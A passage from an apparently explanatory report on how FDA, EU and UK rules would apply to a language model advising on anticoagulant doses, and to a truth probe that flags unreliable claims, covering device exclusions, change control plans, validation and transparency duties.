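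The company could make the advice easier to check by having the model only find the relevant passage and phrase the advice, while ordinary code applies the dosing rule. This would strengthen the case for an exemption but wouldn't guarantee one. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, describes UpDoc, a product that puts a conversational language model in front of a fixed protocol. The FDA cleared it as a device in December 2025. However, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the agency doesn't appear to have authorised any generative AI device. The two accounts may differ over whether a product like UpDoc counts as a generative AI device.

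In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. The paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). For now, the January guidance is the best basis for deciding that.

### Is the probe part of the device?

If the medical model is a device and the doctor sees the probe's flags, the FDA would probably evaluate the model and the probe together. According to Innolitics, the discussion paper proposes evaluating the final product as users will see it, "not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is a general model on which a company builds its product. The same reasoning would apply to a probe, because changing its cutoff changes what the doctor sees.

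The answer is less clear if another company sells the probe as a separate product. The FDA assesses each software function on its own, so it would consider what the flags are for. A drug-interaction warning can qualify for the exclusion if it rests on the current label or another up-to-date source. A warning based only on a low probe score would be harder to exclude because it has no such source.

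The company could also withhold the scores from doctors and use them only to choose which answers its pharmacists should audit. The probe would then be closer to a quality-control tool than to clinical advice, but it would still matter to the FDA if the company relied on it as evidence that the product was safe.

### Does a probe score help a doctor review the advice?

The FDA's recommendations could support flagging unreliable claims for doctors. The agency wants software to show "knowns/unknowns" for the patient, and a low reliability score arguably reveals an unknown, because it indicates that the software couldn't confirm a claim. The FDA also wants the most decision-relevant information to come first. In an answer with a dozen claims, a flag could direct the doctor to the one most worth checking. Finally, the agency worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated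 suggestion. A warning could reduce this bias by making doctors doubt the software.

The argument against is that the law requires the *basis* for a recommendation, and a score isn't a basis. For the 83-year-old, the basis is the label's rule and the patient's age, weight and creatinine. A score of 0.2 next to "5 mg twice daily" suggests that something may be wrong, but it doesn't show that the patient is too old and too light for the full dose. The mammogram software failed partly because it didn't reveal the variables that influenced its recommendation. A probe score doesn't reveal what influenced the model's advice either, and the signal it measures may not influence that advice at all. In Vankadaru and colleagues' tests, steering medical models' activations had no reliable advantage over changing them at random.

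A probe also gives the doctor more to review. Its flags come from a second algorithm with its own training data and error rate, so the company would have to explain that algorithm too. If doctors take an unflagged claim as confirmed, the probe could increase automation bias, making them less likely to catch the errors it misses.

The argument against is stronger as an interpretation of the law, because a probe score can't satisfy the fourth criterion by itself. If the software shows the label's rule and the patient's values, the doctor can check the dose without a score. With only the score, the doctor would have to find the rule and the values elsewhere. A score could still make a display that already satisfies the criterion easier to use.

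The company could test whether the probe encourages doctors to rely on it instead of checking the advice. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. Doctors could review advice with planted dosing errors, only some of which the probe flags. One group would see the label and the patient's values, and the other would also see the probe's flags. If the second group caught more of the flagged errors but fewer of the unflagged ones, the probe would be encouraging this reliance.

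### Does a new round of fine-tuning need review?

A company normally needs to make a new FDA submission if it changes an authorised device in a way that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Fine-tuning can change any answer a model gives, so fine-tuning the model again would usually count as such a change.

The main way to avoid repeated submissions is a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the original device. Under the FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the changes it covers without a new application each time (Ballard Spahr, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

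For the anticoagulant model, a plan might cover yearly fine-tuning on updated drug labels. It would set the test cases and acceptance limits in advance, such as a maximum rate of dosing errors. It should also require the company to refit the probe and reset its cutoff after each fine-tuning, and limit how many false claims the probe misses and how many true claims it flags. Changing which claims the probe flags would change the product, even if the model's advice stayed the same. A new use, such as advising on doses for children, would probably fall outside the plan and need its own submission.

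Updates to the underlying model are harder to plan for when another company makes them. Covington reports that the FDA has asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to such changes, for example through contracts or technical controls. The agency also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, which device makers could then cite with permission. According to Innolitics, a file could include the developer's commitments to give notice of updates, so a company with a probe would know when to retest it.

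The FDA also published draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI devices over their whole life. It covers what to include in a marketing submission and how to design, deploy and maintain a device (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists the main expectations as clear descriptions of the model, validation on representative populations, attention to bias, and monitoring for declining performance. The draft is a good indication of what the FDA wants, but the agency had yet to finalise it in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that month that the agency hoped to finalise the draft over the coming year and also planned to draft guidance on generative AI.

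### What validation might the FDA ask for?

FDA's August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is the best indication of what the agency would expect of a language model. It is neither guidance nor policy, and the agency took comments on it until 19 October. Under the paper's approach, the amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of an error could be. According to Innolitics, advice on adjusting a patient's long-acting insulin ranks as high-risk even if the software only provides information. Advice on anticoagulant doses would probably rank similarly.

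RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices* reports that the FDA is considering tests modelled loosely on how clinicians qualify. The first stage would be benchmarking on large numbers of test cases, without patients. Innolitics lists ten areas that benchmarking could cover, and the device's maker would use those relevant to its product. The questions in this table show how the areas might apply to the anticoagulant case.

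| Area in the FDA's paper | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Does the model urge immediate care when a patient on apixaban reports black stools, a sign of bleeding? |
| Calibration and uncertainty | Does it decline to suggest a dose when the creatinine result is missing? Are claims that the probe scores at 0.9 true about 90% of the time? |
| Clinical knowledge | Does it reduce the dose for a patient who also takes ketoconazole? |
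| Calculations | Does it apply the weight rule correctly at 60 kg and at 61 kg? |
| Robustness | Does it give the same dose when a doctor rewords the question? Does the probe flag the same claims? |
| Results in different groups | Is it as accurate for patients over 80 as for younger ones? |

Current probes would have difficulty passing the calibration test. Mishra and colleagues' probes were badly calibrated, and their best cutoff changed with the writing style.

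Experts would grade the answers, and the FDA wants those experts to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. Innolitics notes that the same condition would apply to a language model used as the grader, so the company couldn't have its own model grade that model's advice.

The second stage would test the product in more realistic conditions. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the options as past patient data, "shadow" use in which doctors don't see the outputs, simulated patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and prospective studies. Shadow use would be a sensible start for the anticoagulant model because it reveals errors on real records without exposing patients to them. The company would also need a study in which doctors see the probe's flags, to learn how they respond.

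Lenz adds that the FDA is still asking how large such studies should be. A study of the probe's catch rate may have to be very large if the model rarely makes errors. Planting errors would allow a smaller study, but planted errors may be easier to detect than the model's own.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It mentions repeated benchmarking, clinicians' review of a sample of outputs, and checks for declining performance. Such monitoring could favour a probe, which can score every claim with little computation. Lenz doubts that much will change, because the FDA has offered similar trade-offs before and been reluctant to make them.

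### Transparency in hospital record systems

A separate US rule, issued by the federal health IT office in 2024, covers the record systems in which doctors would see the advice. Developers of certified systems must give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including what data a tool was trained on and how well it performed in testing. This applies whether or not the tool is a medical device.

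In December 2025, the office proposed removing these "model card" requirements, so certification may not guarantee that hospitals get this information. A hospital that wants it should ask for it in the supplier contract, along with the probe's false alarm and catch rates.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the US exclusion for software whose advice a doctor can check. Software that analyses a patient's data to recommend a treatment generally counts as a medical device in the EU, even if it shows its sources, so the argument over independent review matters less there.

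Under Rule 11 of the Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in risk class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A wrong anticoagulant dose can kill, which points towards class III. The company might argue for a lower class because a doctor makes the final decision. All three classes require an independent assessor, called a notified body, to review the device.

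That review also makes the software a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. During the debate over the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act that would have left most of the high-risk duties to device law. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the final text didn't adopt the proposal, so manufacturers will have to comply with both laws.

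The amendment postponed the deadlines. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The anticoagulant model is a medical device, so its deadline is August 2028, but the Medical Device Regulation already applies to it.

The AI Act will add three duties that matter most for a probe.

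- **Accuracy.** The company has to state the system's accuracy, and how it measured it, in the instructions for use. If it presents the probe as a safeguard, it should probably include the probe's results on realistic dosing errors.
- **Logging.** The system has to record events automatically. Useful logs would include each claim's score, the cutoff, the versions of the model and probe, and whether the doctor saw a flag.
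- **Human oversight.** The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and decide not to use it. The Act also requires that they can stay aware of automation bias.

The AI Act also allows for planned changes. If the company specifies an update in advance and the notified body assesses it in the original review, the update doesn't count as a substantial modification that needs a new assessment. Systems already on the market when the duties begin have a grace period, but it ends if their design changes significantly. A company that launches in 2027 and fine-tunes its model in 2029 could lose this protection, depending on how regulators treat the fine-tuning.

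### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the anticoagulant model would probably also count as a medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) generally treats decision support as a device if it applies automated reasoning to a patient's data, and the agency's guidance gives dose calculations as an example. Software that only displays reference information usually isn't a device.

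The MHRA has tested how these rules work for AI through the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with developers on real products. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) describes the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and included seven technologies, including AI for clinical note-taking. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* gives the results and recommends changes to the regulations, but it isn't formal guidance.

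One finding was that products based on language models can act outside their intended purpose if they lack guardrails. For example, the anticoagulant model might answer a question about chemotherapy. A truth probe wouldn't prevent this, because a correct claim about chemotherapy should get a high score. The company would need a separate check that the question is within scope.

The programme also found that limits for planned updates should reflect clinical importance. An average accuracy target wouldn't be enough if a new version did better on routine questions but missed dangerous drug interactions more often. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) describes how an NHS England team used the programme to explore ways of updating a language model tool quickly while keeping patients safe.

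The Airlock's work on explainability is more relevant to the probe. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report* describes how users of a "black box" model can see its inputs and outputs but can't easily trace the steps between them, which makes the result hard to verify. A probe reads some of those steps but reduces them to a score, so a doctor shown a score of 0.2 for a 5 mg dose of apixaban still can't trace how the model chose the dose or how the probe reached the score.

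Regulators may issue new rules. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and UK officials at an October 2026 conference discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI.

### Do regulators mention internal monitoring?

No US, EU or UK regulator appears to require or endorse monitoring a medical model's hidden states. The FDA's decision support guidance doesn't mention it. In Innolitics' account of the August discussion paper, the closest point is a question about whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring after a product goes on sale. Such an agent could be a probe, but it could equally be a second language model that reads the answers. Innolitics lists information that model developers could file with the FDA, including a model's architecture, its known failures in healthcare and whether audit logs are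 available. The list doesn't include access to hidden states, which a device maker would need to run a probe.

The AI Act comes closest to addressing probes in its rules on human oversight, which refer to the "interpretation tools and methods available" for understanding a system's output. A probe might count as such a tool, but the Act doesn't require developers to build one.

Regulators would probably treat a probe like any other safety feature. A company could choose to include one, but would have to prove that it works in the product being sold. A good AUROC on exam questions would be weak evidence that the probe can flag unreliable claims about anticoagulant doses.
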